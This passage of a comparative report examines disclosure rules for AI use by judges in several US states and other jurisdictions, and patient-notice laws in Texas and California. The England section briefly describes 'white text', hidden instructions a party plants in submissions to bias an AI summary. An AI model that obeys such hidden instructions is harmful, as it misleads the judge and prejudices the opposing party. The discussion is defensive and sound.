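Suppose a judge has an LLM draft a twenty-paragraph order denying a motion, rewrites one paragraph and signs the result. AI wrote about 95% of the order, which is surely a substantial portion by length. It may not be a substantial portion if "substantial" means important, because the nineteen AI-written paragraphs might only recount the history of the case while the judge's paragraph gives the reasons. Under the adopted wording, the order clearly does not consist "entirely" of AI outputs, because the judge rewrote one paragraph.

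The judge does not have to disclose AI use under either wording, because ruling on a motion is part of the adjudicative role, which both the draft and the adopted rule exclude. Only Standard 10.80 applies, and it lets the judge decide whether to disclose. The change from "substantial" to "entirely" so matters mainly for staff. It could also matter in a court that extended its own policy to judges' decisions, since the rule allows courts to be stricter.

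| What happens to the LLM's draft | "Substantial portion" (March 2025 draft) | "Entirely" (adopted rule) |
|---|---|---|
| A judge rewrites one paragraph of an order and signs it | Not due | Not due |
| A staff attorney rewrites one paragraph of an order and the judge signs it | Probably due | Not due |
| A staff attorney changes nothing and the judge signs the order as it is | Probably due | Probably due |
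| A clerk rewrites one paragraph of a guide for the court's website | Due | Not due |

The staff attorney's entry in the table is "probably" because the task force admitted that such cases are hard to classify. The attorney's work falls under the rule, but the judge could say that the whole order is adjudicative and falls under the standard. An order written entirely by AI may therefore need a label if a staff attorney generated it but not if the judge did. Signing such an order unread would be a more serious problem than omitting the label, because California's ethics code requires judges to decide their cases personally.

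### New York's approved tools

New York's court system announced an interim policy on AI use on 10 October 2025. The full text accompanies the announcement, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025). The policy covers everything that judges and staff do on court-owned devices and any court work they do on other devices. They may use only generative AI products approved by the court system's technology division, and only after an initial training course. The first list of approved products included the free version of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a chatbot that runs within the court system's own Microsoft account.

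The policy bars users from entering confidential information into a public AI model. It treats party names and docket numbers as confidential, along with every document filed in any court. Even public filings are covered, because a judge might later seal the case. Users must also review whatever AI produces for accuracy and bias, and judges may not involve AI in their decisions. An approved product is not necessarily suitable for every task, and a judge can forbid staff to use it.

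The court system amended the policy in May 2026. Lebovits (2026) reports in *AI and the Courts* that the technology division has since removed ChatGPT from the list and blocked it on court-owned devices. Copilot Chat is now the court system's preferred tool, although the policy includes a warning that general-purpose AI programs are "not suitable for legal writing and legal research". This warning is in an explanatory part of the October text, not in its mandatory requirements.

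AI tools built for legal research might suit judges better, but New York has not approved them. Lebovits, a trial judge in Manhattan, complains that judges from 47 states have the AI version of Westlaw while New York's do not. A New York judge who wants AI help with an opinion must therefore use a general chatbot and check its output against other sources. The parties have more reason to want to know about this use of a chatbot than about a search in a legal database.

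### Telling the parties in New York

The October 2025 policy does not require disclosure of AI use to the parties, and Lebovits describes no such requirement in the amended version. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the advisory committee that drafted the policy lists "possible disclosure requirements when judges use AI" as a topic for judges' training but does not propose any.

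An appendix on judicial ethics allows judges to use approved tools to help draft and edit opinions, as long as the reasoning and the decision remain their own. They may not rely on AI to confirm that a case exists, or use it to investigate facts outside the record. The appendix urges judges to use AI "with transparency", but does not specify whom they should tell. The appendix is advisory. The separate committee that answers judges' ethics questions took no part in writing it and, as of December 2025, had issued no formal opinion on AI.

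The appendix cites an older duty that might apply. New York judges may get advice from a "disinterested expert on the law" only if they tell the parties whom they consulted, give them a copy of any written advice and let them respond. A judge who asks Copilot Chat whether a statute covers the facts of a case receives something much like written advice. If the duty extended to software, it would require much more than California's label, because the parties could read and rebut the AI's answer before the judge ruled.

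Lebovits points out that the provision describes the expert as a person, which an AI tool is not, and that AI does not naturally fit the exception for consulting court staff either. That exception lets a judge consult a law clerk without telling anyone, so the comparison between AI and a clerk is weaker, at least in New York. One could instead treat the chatbot as a kind of reference book, which judges may consult freely. The appendix warns judges to keep AI output out of their decisions if it amounts to improper outside information or an *ex parte* communication, but gives no test for telling when it does.

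Lawyers in New York do not generally have to disclose AI use in court papers either, under a rule in force since 1 June 2026, according to a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026). The advisory committee reasoned, much as the Fifth Circuit did, that lawyers must check their papers anyway. Individual judges may still set rules for their own courtrooms. Lebovits names five who require lawyers to disclose AI use, though the court system's policy does not require those judges to disclose their own use.

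### What thirteen early adopters do

*Judicial use of generative AI*, published by the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, offers some evidence on how judges regard disclosure. It summarises hour-long interviews that the center and the Thomson Reuters Institute held with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. The judges came from ten states, ranged from trial judges to chief justices, and were promised anonymity. All 13 used generative AI, but this doesn't show how common its use is among judges, because the project had sought out early adopters.

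The judges used AI mainly for tasks other than deciding cases, such as finding ideas for speeches, planning training events and transcribing meeting notes. Some had also tried using it to summarise documents or suggest questions for oral argument. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that others had it draft opinions, but only after they had decided the case themselves. Several said they treated AI like a judicial intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Several avoided it for legal research because checking the results took up the time it saved, although research was the most common use in the survey of federal judges.

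Judges in California and New York need not tell litigants when they decide a case themselves and then have AI draft the opinion. The centre's summary mentions disclosure only once, in its list of risks, where the entry on "negative public perception" refers to judges "considering policies and disclosures to aid transparency". This suggests the judges see disclosure more as a way to maintain public confidence than as a duty to the parties. The evidence is thin, however, because the summary does not cover how many of them had ever disclosed AI use or what they would tell a litigant who asked.

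### Who could find a breach, and what would follow

In California, a litigant who suspects undisclosed AI use will usually have only the document itself as evidence. Lebovits lists features that may suggest AI, such as very uniform sentence lengths and case citations that are never connected to the facts. He cautions that these are not proof and that a skilled user can edit them out. He considers records of how someone produced the text, including draft histories, clerks' emails and prompt logs, to be better evidence. Rule 10.430 does not require courts to keep such records. Some commenters proposed recordkeeping requirements, but the task force left them out because its consultation had not expressly covered the subject.

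The rule also sets no penalty, so enforcement is up to each court. A clerk who left off a required label would presumably face ordinary workplace discipline. A judge who did not disclose AI help with a decision would not have broken Standard 10.80. California's Commission on Judicial Performance could discipline a judge who let AI decide a case, but it would need evidence of what happened in chambers.

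New York's court system is better able to find such evidence. Microsoft logs and retains users' Copilot Chat prompts and the responses, and Lebovits warns judges that administrators may retrieve these logs for disciplinary, litigation or other authorised purposes. An investigator could learn from them whether a judge asked for a draft order or asked who should win. But the logs would not include a judge's use of ChatGPT on a home computer, and they cannot show how carefully a judge read an answer. The policy also gives litigants no right to see them.

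The October policy has no penalties either. New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct enforces the rules of judicial conduct, so it could pursue a judge who delegated a decision to AI or leaked confidential information through a public chatbot. It would have much less basis to pursue a judge who used Copilot Chat, checked the result and told nobody, because that judge would have followed the policy.

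The more practical course for a litigant in either state is to look for errors in the order and appeal. Lebovits cites *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), in which a Georgia appeals court set aside a trial court's order that relied on nonexistent cases. The appeals court also imposed a $2,500 penalty on a lawyer in the case.

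## Courts in England and Wales, Colombia, Canada and India

Judges in England and Wales may use AI in preparing a judgment without telling the parties, much as American federal judges may. Colombia's constitutional court expects judges to mark AI's contribution in the decision. Canada's Federal Court has promised to consult the public before it uses AI in making judgments, and the Indian state of Kerala requires its lower courts to log each use of AI. All four jurisdictions currently leave the decision to a human judge, but they differ on who should know that a judge used AI and whether they should know before or after the ruling.

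### The English guidance

The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), covers judges, tribunal members and the clerks and assistants who work for them. It suggests using AI to summarise long texts, plan talks and do routine administration. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently, or for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not reason convincingly. That assessment is more than a year old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

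The guidance covers disclosure in one sentence, which states that judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. It gives no separate reason for applying this to AI, but its other provisions suggest one. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, must check whatever an AI tool produces, and "must always read the underlying documents". If a judge does all this, AI is only a "secondary tool", and litigants lose little by not being told about it. Lawyers likewise need not mention AI if they use it responsibly, although this depends on context. Litigants without lawyers are in a weaker position, because a judge who suspects that one of them used a chatbot may ask about it and about any checks, while the litigant has no matching right to question the judge.

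The argument is fairly strong for research, because a judgment cites its authorities and anyone can look them up. It is weaker for summaries, because a judgment doesn't show what a summary left out, and a judge who relied on the summary may not know either. The judge could solve this by reading the documents, but nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell whether the judge did.

The guidance also warns judges about "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document for a computer to read without a person seeing them. A hidden line in one side's submissions could tilt an AI summary in that side's favour. The guidance treats this as another reason for judges to take personal responsibility. But the opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to search the electronic file for hidden text, and they would be more likely to do so if they knew the judge was using AI to summarise it.

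Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, added a position statement in October 2026, shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* complements the 2025 guidance without replacing it, so the sentence on preparatory work still stands. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. This partly addresses the worry about outside material, because the tool cannot fetch a web page about the case that the parties have never seen, though it still draws on its training. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a central steering group must assess each new tool or use before it goes ahead.

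The statement tells the public which uses of AI the judiciary has tested, including transcription, redaction and building chronologies. Birss has also said that he uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks for inconsistencies, as Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports. In a speech covered in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), he said other judges use AI to suggest how to anonymise judgments they have already prepared. Both uses are mild because the judge has already decided the case. But the parties to a particular case cannot learn from speeches and policy statements whether or how the judge used AI in theirs. These sources probably also give an incomplete picture of the judiciary because judges' informal use of AI falls outside any pilot, as the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence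 and justice* points out.

England may soon be stricter with witnesses than with judges. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). An obvious reason to treat witnesses differently from lawyers is that a witness statement has little value unless it is the witness's own account, whereas a lawyer can adopt anyone's good argument. A judgment is more like a witness statement than a lawyer's brief in this respect, because the parties are entitled to the judge's own view of the case.

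### What Judge McNall told the parties

In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a judge in the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, disclosed his use of AI although he did not have to. The case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), concerned eleven appeals over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers had applied for HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over five categories of documents, and McNall decided the application on written submissions alone. He ordered HMRC to search again and produce documents in four categories, two of which he narrowed. He refused the fifth, which covered HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

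Eight of the decision's fifty paragraphs are about AI. McNall wrote that he had used it "principally" to summarise the documents, that he treated the summaries only as a first draft, and that he had satisfied himself they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. He noted that judges could use Copilot Chat through the judiciary's own accounts without making the data public. He wrote that he alone had weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order.

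He explained less about why he was disclosing this. He repeated the guidance's sentence about preparatory work, then wrote that it seemed "appropriate, in this case" to say what he had done. The most likely reason is that this was the first decision in which he had used AI. He also cited *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, a 2025 decision of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from his own tribunal. Under *Medpro*, it must be clear from a fair reading of a decision that the judge has "brought their own independent judgment to bear". He may have made the statement partly to meet that standard openly.

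McNall said the case suited AI because he had a single procedural question to decide, both sides had put their whole positions in writing, and he did not have to judge whether anyone was honest. This would be a sensible test for other judges. A judge can check a summary of written argument against the original, but a summary of a witness's evidence may leave out the hesitation that made the judge doubt the witness.

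The statement is more informative than most because McNall named the task he used AI for, named one he did not use it for, and described his check. But "principally" allows for other uses, and he did not identify which of the five rounds of submissions he had summarised. The parties also learned that he had used AI only when they received the decision, so they could not object beforehand or correct a summary.

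Although the disclosure came after the event, the parties could still use it. Each side could compare its own submissions with McNall's account of them, and a party that found a serious misreading had 56 days to apply for permission to appeal. The disclosure was therefore more useful to them than knowing only that the judge had used "AI". It could not prove that the judgment was McNall's own, which the parties had to take on trust.

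Other judges may have drawn a less encouraging lesson from the press coverage. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the United Kingdom. The headline suggests more than McNall admitted, which was that he had used AI to summarise documents and treated the summaries as a first draft.

A party who suspects that an English judge used AI without disclosing it has no right to be told. The party may seek permission to appeal, but must identify an error in the decision, such as an invented authority or a missing reason. The *Medpro* standard helps little because an appeal judge applies it by reading the decision, and a fluent AI draft that the first judge barely checked might well pass. The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office handles complaints about judges' personal conduct but doesn't review their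 decisions. A judge who checked the AI output but didn't disclose using it has followed the guidance.

### Colombia's duty to show AI output

The debate in Colombia began with a ruling in which the judge disclosed his use of ChatGPT. In January 2023 a labour judge in Cartagena heard an appeal in a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. The case was about whether the health insurer of a boy with autism should waive his fees, pay for transport to his therapy and guarantee comprehensive treatment. The judge ruled for the boy. He put legal questions about autistic children's right to health care to ChatGPT and copied the questions and answers into his reasons. He said he did this to extend the arguments for the decision he had adopted.

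The constitutional court chose the case for review and decided it on 2 August 2024 (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia T-323/24*, 2024). The three-judge panel first held that the judge had not violated due process, which entitles people to a decision by a human judge who gives reasons. It found that ChatGPT had not replaced him, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting it. The panel then considered the boy's rights to health and social security.

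The order of events was thus decisive. Under West Virginia's advice, too, a judge must settle the outcome before a program helps with the draft. But outsiders can rarely establish the order. The Cartagena ruling contained enough ordinary legal reasoning to stand without the chatbot's answers. This supported the judge's account, but a judge who asked a chatbot first and then wrote up the legal reasoning could produce a ruling that looked the same.

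The court then set criteria for future use, the first of which is transparency. Judges must show clearly and precisely that they used AI, how much they used it, and where its output appears in the proceedings or the decision. The parties should then be fully informed of the use and have an effective chance to contest it, since they cannot rebut a chatbot's statement of the law without knowing that the judge received one. This requirement applies much more widely than California's, which exempts any document that a person has edited.

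The requirement to show where the output appears works well for text copied from a chatbot, as in Cartagena, where the reader could see each answer in full. It is harder to apply to a judge in McNall's position. A summary may influence which arguments the judge takes seriously even if none of its text appears in the decision, so there is no passage to mark. The judge could still comply by naming the summarised documents and attaching the summaries, which would let the parties check for omissions.

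Timing also limits the chance to contest AI output. The Cartagena judge was deciding an appeal, and the parties to a *tutela* have no further appeal after that. They depend on review by the constitutional court, which selects only a small fraction of cases. To contest AI output effectively, a party would often need to see it before the ruling. The court's wording allows for this, because it covers output used during proceedings as well as in decisions.

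It is less certain how firmly the duty binds other judges. The court calls transparency an obligation but lists it among "guiding criteria" for the proper use of AI. Because the court derived these criteria from due process, a litigant can argue that undisclosed AI use is a constitutional defect in the ruling, not just a failure to follow good practice. The Cartagena case does not settle whether this argument would succeed, because the judge in that case had disclosed his use of AI.

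The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers Colombia's judiciary, sent all judicial staff a link to the judgment and a plain summary in *Divulgación y ABC de la Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). On 16 December 2024 it adopted guidelines for the whole judicial branch in *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024). In the preamble (also in the English translation, *Agreement No. PCSJA24-12243*, 2024), the council warns that errors and bias in AI answers may lead to violations of fundamental rights. It adds that specialised tools, built on an institution's own knowledge and supervised by people, could overcome some of the limitations. Like the English judiciary, the council sees better tools as part of the answer, though using them would not show a litigant which parts of a ruling came from AI.

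A Colombian litigant who suspects a court of using AI without disclosing it can bring a *tutela* against that court. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports one that succeeded. A man was on trial for sexual offences against a child under 14. Before closing arguments, his lawyers found a draft judgment in the digital case file that showed signs of AI use. It assessed the evidence, convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned a decision of the Cali appeals court and upheld his rights to due process and an impartial trial.

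The man's case would have been nearly as strong if a clerk had written the whole draft, because a judgment that weighs the evidence before the defence has finished suggests that the judge has already made up his mind. The case is better evidence that Colombian courts will act when a judge prejudges a trial than that they will act on undisclosed AI use alone. The defence discovered the draft by luck, because someone had left it in a file that the lawyers could open.

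### Canada's promise to consult first

Canada's Federal Court, which hears immigration, intellectual property and other disputes under federal law, makes its disclosure as an institution. In its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the court undertakes to consult the public before using AI, particularly automated decision-making tools, to make judgments and orders. The undertaking covers any decision in a proceeding, including how the court determines the issues that the parties raise. The court first gave this undertaking in the December 2023 version and kept it in the September 2025 update.

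The court says it is concerned that AI could damage judicial independence and public confidence, so it is to inform the public before it begins using AI. This is the only one of the four systems that lets people object in advance. Until the court holds a consultation, a litigant can also assume that no authorised AI tool decided any part of the case, whereas an English litigant can infer nothing from a judgment that does not mention AI.

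"Using AI in making judgments" could be read broadly, to cover any AI output that feeds into the reasons, including summaries like McNall's, or narrowly, to cover only software that decides an issue. Other parts of the document favour the narrow reading. The court lists legal research among the tasks that AI can assist. It also promises to make judges and their clerks aware that they must verify any AI output "they may be inclined to use in their work", which would be odd if they could use none. So a clerk could probably research a point with an LLM, and a judge could rely on the result, without any consultation and without telling the parties.

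"Public consultation" is vague too. An opinion piece reposted in Ken on Threats' *Artificial intelligence should not be allowed to adjudicate cases* complains that the court promised a consultation without describing it. The court could satisfy the wording with a notice on its website and a month for comments, or with hearings across the country. It also wouldn't need the public's agreement, so it could go ahead even if most replies opposed it.

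The court has been more specific about translation. In 2023 it planned a pilot in which AI would translate its decisions. By September 2025 AI tools were assisting human translators, and the court announced this on the same page, along with a quality-control system. One public notice seems enough for a use that is the same in every case and leaves a human translator in charge. It would suit legal research less well, because a judge may use AI for anything from none to all of the authorities in a judgment. The court also promises to allow external audits of any AI-assisted data processing it adopts. Auditors could find problems that no single litigant would notice, but they would examine the court's systems rather than a particular ruling.

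The court requires more disclosure from parties than from its judges. Anyone who uses AI to create or generate new content in a document for the court must declare it in the first paragraph, as Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) explains. The declaration informs both the court and the opposing side. A party must therefore disclose that an LLM wrote the background section of a brief, but a judge whose clerk uses an LLM to write that section of a judgment has no such individual duty.

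The undertaking includes no remedy for a litigant who thinks a judge broke it. The litigant would ordinarily appeal, but in immigration cases, which make up much of the court's work, a party can appeal only if the judge who decided the case certifies that it raises a serious question of general importance. A litigant could also complain to the Canadian Judicial Council, which investigates judges' conduct. Either route would require evidence, and neither the judge nor the clerk has to record anything for the parties to see.

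### Kerala's log

Kerala's High Court issued India's first policy on judges' use of AI on 19 July 2025. It applies to the district courts, where most cases begin, and covers judges, permanent staff, law clerks and interns, according to Dhanam's *No AI in judgments*. Interns are easy to overlook, as the CorMedix opinion in New Jersey showed. The policy bans using AI to reach findings, grant relief or write orders and judgments. Judges and staff may use only tools that the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved, which rules out ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*.

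For the uses it still permits, the policy requires a detailed audit log. Each entry must record the tool and how someone verified its output, according to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025). NDTV reports that the policy aims for transparency, as well as fairness, confidentiality and accountability, but the log is a record for the courts, not a notice to litigants. The Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in a catalogue of AI instruments, accordingly classifies the policy as internal.

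An internal log with an entry on verification gives a supervisor something to check, whereas a judge who announces "I used AI" may have verified nothing. A log also avoids misleading headlines like those McNall's statement attracted. If Kerala had approved a summarising tool and a judge used it as McNall did, the log would show which tool was used and how the judge checked the summary, and the parties would not be told.

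Kerala's log is a poor way to catch the worst breaches, however. A judge who breaks the ban by asking ChatGPT on a private phone who should win is unlikely to record it. New York's automatic Copilot logs are harder to evade, but they don't cover private devices either. Kerala's log will mostly contain careful uses of approved tools by people who follow the rules. These entries may help the High Court decide which tools to approve, but the court will learn little from them about people who break the rules.

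Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports that the policy provides for penalties. The High Court is well placed to impose them because the Indian constitution gives it control over the district courts. A litigant who suspects AI use can appeal or complain to the High Court, which could then demand the log. A missing entry for a judgment full of invented cases would be damaging evidence. But the litigant must raise the suspicion without seeing the log, usually based on errors in the judgment. Giving parties the entries for their own case on request would remove much of this difficulty with little extra work.

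According to TaxGuru, the High Court of Gujarat became the second Indian court to adopt an AI policy, after the Supreme Court published a paper on AI in November 2025. Gujarat's policy also has rules on verification, personal accountability and the consequences of a violation.

### The European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, the duty to inform people comes from a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, and depends on whether a system is "high-risk". The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Purely administrative aids, such as software that anonymises judgments, fall outside the list, and tools that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task may too. A company that sold courts a tool for summarising evidence would probably argue that the tool was only preparatory,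 but a summary that shapes what the judge notices comes close to interpreting the facts.

The word "intended" also matters, because the classification depends largely on the purpose for which the maker supplies the system. A research tool built for judges clearly could count as high-risk. A general chatbot is harder to classify, though the Act can treat anyone who turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose as its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

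When a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people, the organisation using it must tell them so. This duty applies only to individuals, so a company that is party to a lawsuit need not be informed. A person seriously affected by the decision may also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. These rules are closer to Colombia's than to England's because they aim to let people understand and challenge decisions, but the Act does not require anyone to mark AI output in the text of a judgment.

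These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so whether a litigant can rely on them yet depends on that postponement. Once they apply, anyone who suspects undisclosed use can complain to the national authority that supervises such systems. But the authority may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity, so anyone who wants the ruling overturned must still appeal.

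## Texas and California: laws on telling patients

Texas requires clinicians to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, even if they check its output carefully. California requires a notice only on AI-written messages about a patient's health that no licensed clinician has read. A doctor who asks an LLM about a suspected muscle strain and then orders a scan would therefore have to tell the patient about the LLM in Texas but not in California.

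Laws like these now affect most doctors. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question in early 2026 used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes, up from 38% in 2023. The association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, but that figure includes another 9% who were unsure which of these uses their practice offered, so 72% is the better measure of actual use.

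The most common use of AI was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%). Fewer physicians used it to summarise patients' charts (28%), draft replies to patients' messages (19%) or help with diagnosis (17%). A disclosure duty that covered only help with diagnosis would seem to reach about one physician in six. But a physician who asks an LLM to summarise the standard of care with a particular patient in mind is close to asking it for a treatment recommendation.

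Physicians in the survey also ranked seven regulatory steps by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first, and new requirements to tell patients came last. The low ranking doesn't show that physicians oppose telling patients, since telling a patient about a tool gives the doctor no reason to think it is more reliable.

### Two Texas laws

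Texas passed two laws in 2025 that require disclosure of AI use to patients. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* points out that neither law focuses on AI in health care. Senate Bill 1188 (SB 1188) is mainly about electronic health records, including where providers may store them and how they record a patient's sex. House Bill 149 (HB 149) is a general AI law, and its health provision is one subsection of a section that otherwise covers government agencies whose AI systems interact with the public.

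The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* allows a health care practitioner to use AI "for diagnostic purposes", which include recommending a course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. The practitioner must act within the scope of their licence, no other law may forbid the use, and the practitioner must review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, the review is meant to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed. A practitioner who uses AI in this way must also disclose it to patients.

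HB 149's disclosure duty applies in more situations. The duty is in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, and applies when anyone uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must tell the patient or the patient's representative about it, even if the use of AI would be obvious.

| | SB 1188 | HB 149 |
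|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Trigger | AI used for diagnostic purposes | AI used in relation to a health care service or treatment |
| Who must disclose | The practitioner | The provider of the service or treatment |
| Timing | Not specified | By the date the service or treatment is first provided |
| Form | Not specified | Clear, conspicuous and in plain language; may be a web link |
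| Emergencies | No exception | As soon as reasonably possible |
| Who enforces | State health commission, licensing agencies, attorney general | Attorney general; licensing agencies in some cases |
| Civil penalty per violation | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $25,000 if knowing | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not |

HB 149 became law despite some doubt about whether Texas could enforce it. Congress was then considering a bill that would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, and the governor wrote in his signing message that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would end up requiring. The US Senate removed the ban from the bill in July 2025.

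### Overlaps and gaps in the Texas laws

Both laws apply to an AI tool that suggests a diagnosis. A doctor can probably comply with both by giving the patient, before or at the first appointment, one plain written notice that mentions diagnosis.

HB 149's reach beyond diagnosis is less clear. The provider must give the same disclosure as a government agency, that the person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". A patient does interact with a chatbot that asks about her symptoms. But she doesn't interact with software that reads her scan in another room, so the law, taken literally, would make the provider tell her something untrue.

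The duty could be read to cover only AI systems that patients deal with directly. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says the law may affect virtually any AI system used in connection with care. This broad reading better fits the wording that triggers the duty, since a legislature that meant only chatbots would probably not have written "in relation to", but the narrow reading better fits the required notice. A cautious practice would follow the broad reading and adapt the wording of the notice to also cover tools that write up visits or summarise charts.

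SB 1188 does not define artificial intelligence, so it is unclear whether, for example, a doctor must now disclose using an automatic electrocardiogram reader.

Neither law requires the provider to name the tool or explain what it did. The National Law Review notes that SB 1188 does not specify whether the disclosure should be spoken or written. A line on the registration form such as "we may use AI in your care" might therefore satisfy both laws. HB 149's deadline encourages a general notice like this because nobody knows on the first day of treatment which tools a doctor will use in the following months. The deadline is also only a date, so a patient who has a scan in the morning could apparently receive the notice that afternoon.

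A general notice does little to help a patient make a choice. She learns that AI may be involved, but not whether it affected her diagnosis, and neither law gives her a right to refuse AI or to have a human do the work alone. She can ask the doctor for details or go elsewhere, if she has the time and her insurance allows it.

Doctors also must know what they are disclosing. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, a Texas Medical Association article, suggests that practices review their AI systems and disclosure procedures, including how vendors use the tools and the data they collect. The 9% of surveyed physicians who were unsure what their practice offered would need such a review before they could comply. Judge Neals also didn't know that an intern had used ChatGPT, but a Texas doctor who carelessly fails to find out about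 AI use risks a penalty for negligence.

### How Texas would find and punish a breach

SB 1188 requires the state's health commission or the relevant licensing agency to investigate every credible allegation of a violation. The attorney general can seek an injunction or a civil penalty after one violation, but an agency can suspend or revoke a licence under the law only after three.

The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The $5,000 limit applies to each negligent violation in a year, "regardless of how long the violation continues during that year". Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic tool on 300 patients in a year and negligently fails to tell any of them. She would owe at most $5,000 if the court treats this as one continuing violation, but up to $1.5 million if it counts each patient as a separate violation.

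HB 149 gives patients no right to sue, but they can complain through the attorney general's website. The attorney general must notify the provider of an alleged violation and then wait 60 days. The provider avoids any penalty if it cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another. Otherwise, it can owe up to $40,000 a day for a continued violation. Licensing agencies can add sanctions, including fines of up to $100,000, but only after a provider has been found in violation and the attorney general has recommended it.

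A provider may be unable to cure a missed notice. A clinic can write to former patients and correct its forms, but it can't tell people about the AI before treatment they have already had. If a court treated the omission as incurable, the penalty would be at least $80,000, about seven times the maximum for a curable one. The 60-day cure period suggests that the legislature wanted ordinary lapses corrected rather than punished, so a court may well accept late notice as a cure.

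Both laws depend on somebody noticing that a patient wasn't told. A patient who received no notice has little reason to suspect that AI was involved, because a diagnosis looks the same either way. A colleague or a lawyer who obtains the records in a malpractice case is more likely to know. Neither law requires providers to keep proof that they told the patient, though a signed form would be the obvious way to answer a complaint.

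### California's notice on unread messages

California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030) took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) in the Journal of Medical Regulation. The law, *AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024), applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their health. It does not cover messages about appointments, billing or other clerical matters.

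Each message must state that generative AI produced it and give clear instructions for reaching a human, such as a clinician or office staff member. In a letter or email, the statement must appear prominently at the beginning. It must stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and it must be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. These rules are far more exact than anything in the Texas laws. The instructions for reaching a person also give patients a way to act on the disclosure, which a Texas notice need not provide.

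No notice is needed if a licensed or certified clinician has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption during the bill's passage. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists an amendment exempting written messages that a clinician has reviewed, but also describes an earlier approach, under which such messages would carry a label saying that AI generated them and a human reviewed them. The final law does not require this label, and its exemption also covers spoken messages.

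The exemption fits the aim of the bill's author, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon. Her fact sheet, which the board quotes, describes patients who "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". If a doctor has read and approved a message, the patient is communicating with the doctor, at least in the sense that the doctor vouches for it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to check messages, since they can avoid the label by having a clinician read each one.

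But the law does not define "read and reviewed", so a nurse who glances at forty drafts in ten minutes and sends them all unchanged has arguably read and reviewed every one. The reviewer also does not have to be the patient's own doctor or know much about the condition. California's courts have a somewhat stricter rule for their own staff, who must label a public document written entirely by AI even if someone read it and found nothing to change.

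Medical boards deal with doctors who break the law, while the state enforces it against clinics and hospitals through its usual licensing process. A missing label is easier to spot than a missing Texas notice because the patient has the message. But she cannot tell from the wording whether a clinician read it, and the law does not require the clinic to keep a record of the review. An investigator would probably have to rely on the messaging system's logs, which may show who opened a draft and for how long.

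AB 3030 does not cover AI that advises the clinician. According to the board, the state's main law on doctors, the Medical Practice Act, does not specifically require them to tell patients about AI. A doctor may still need to mention AI for other reasons, for example under privacy law if software records the appointment.

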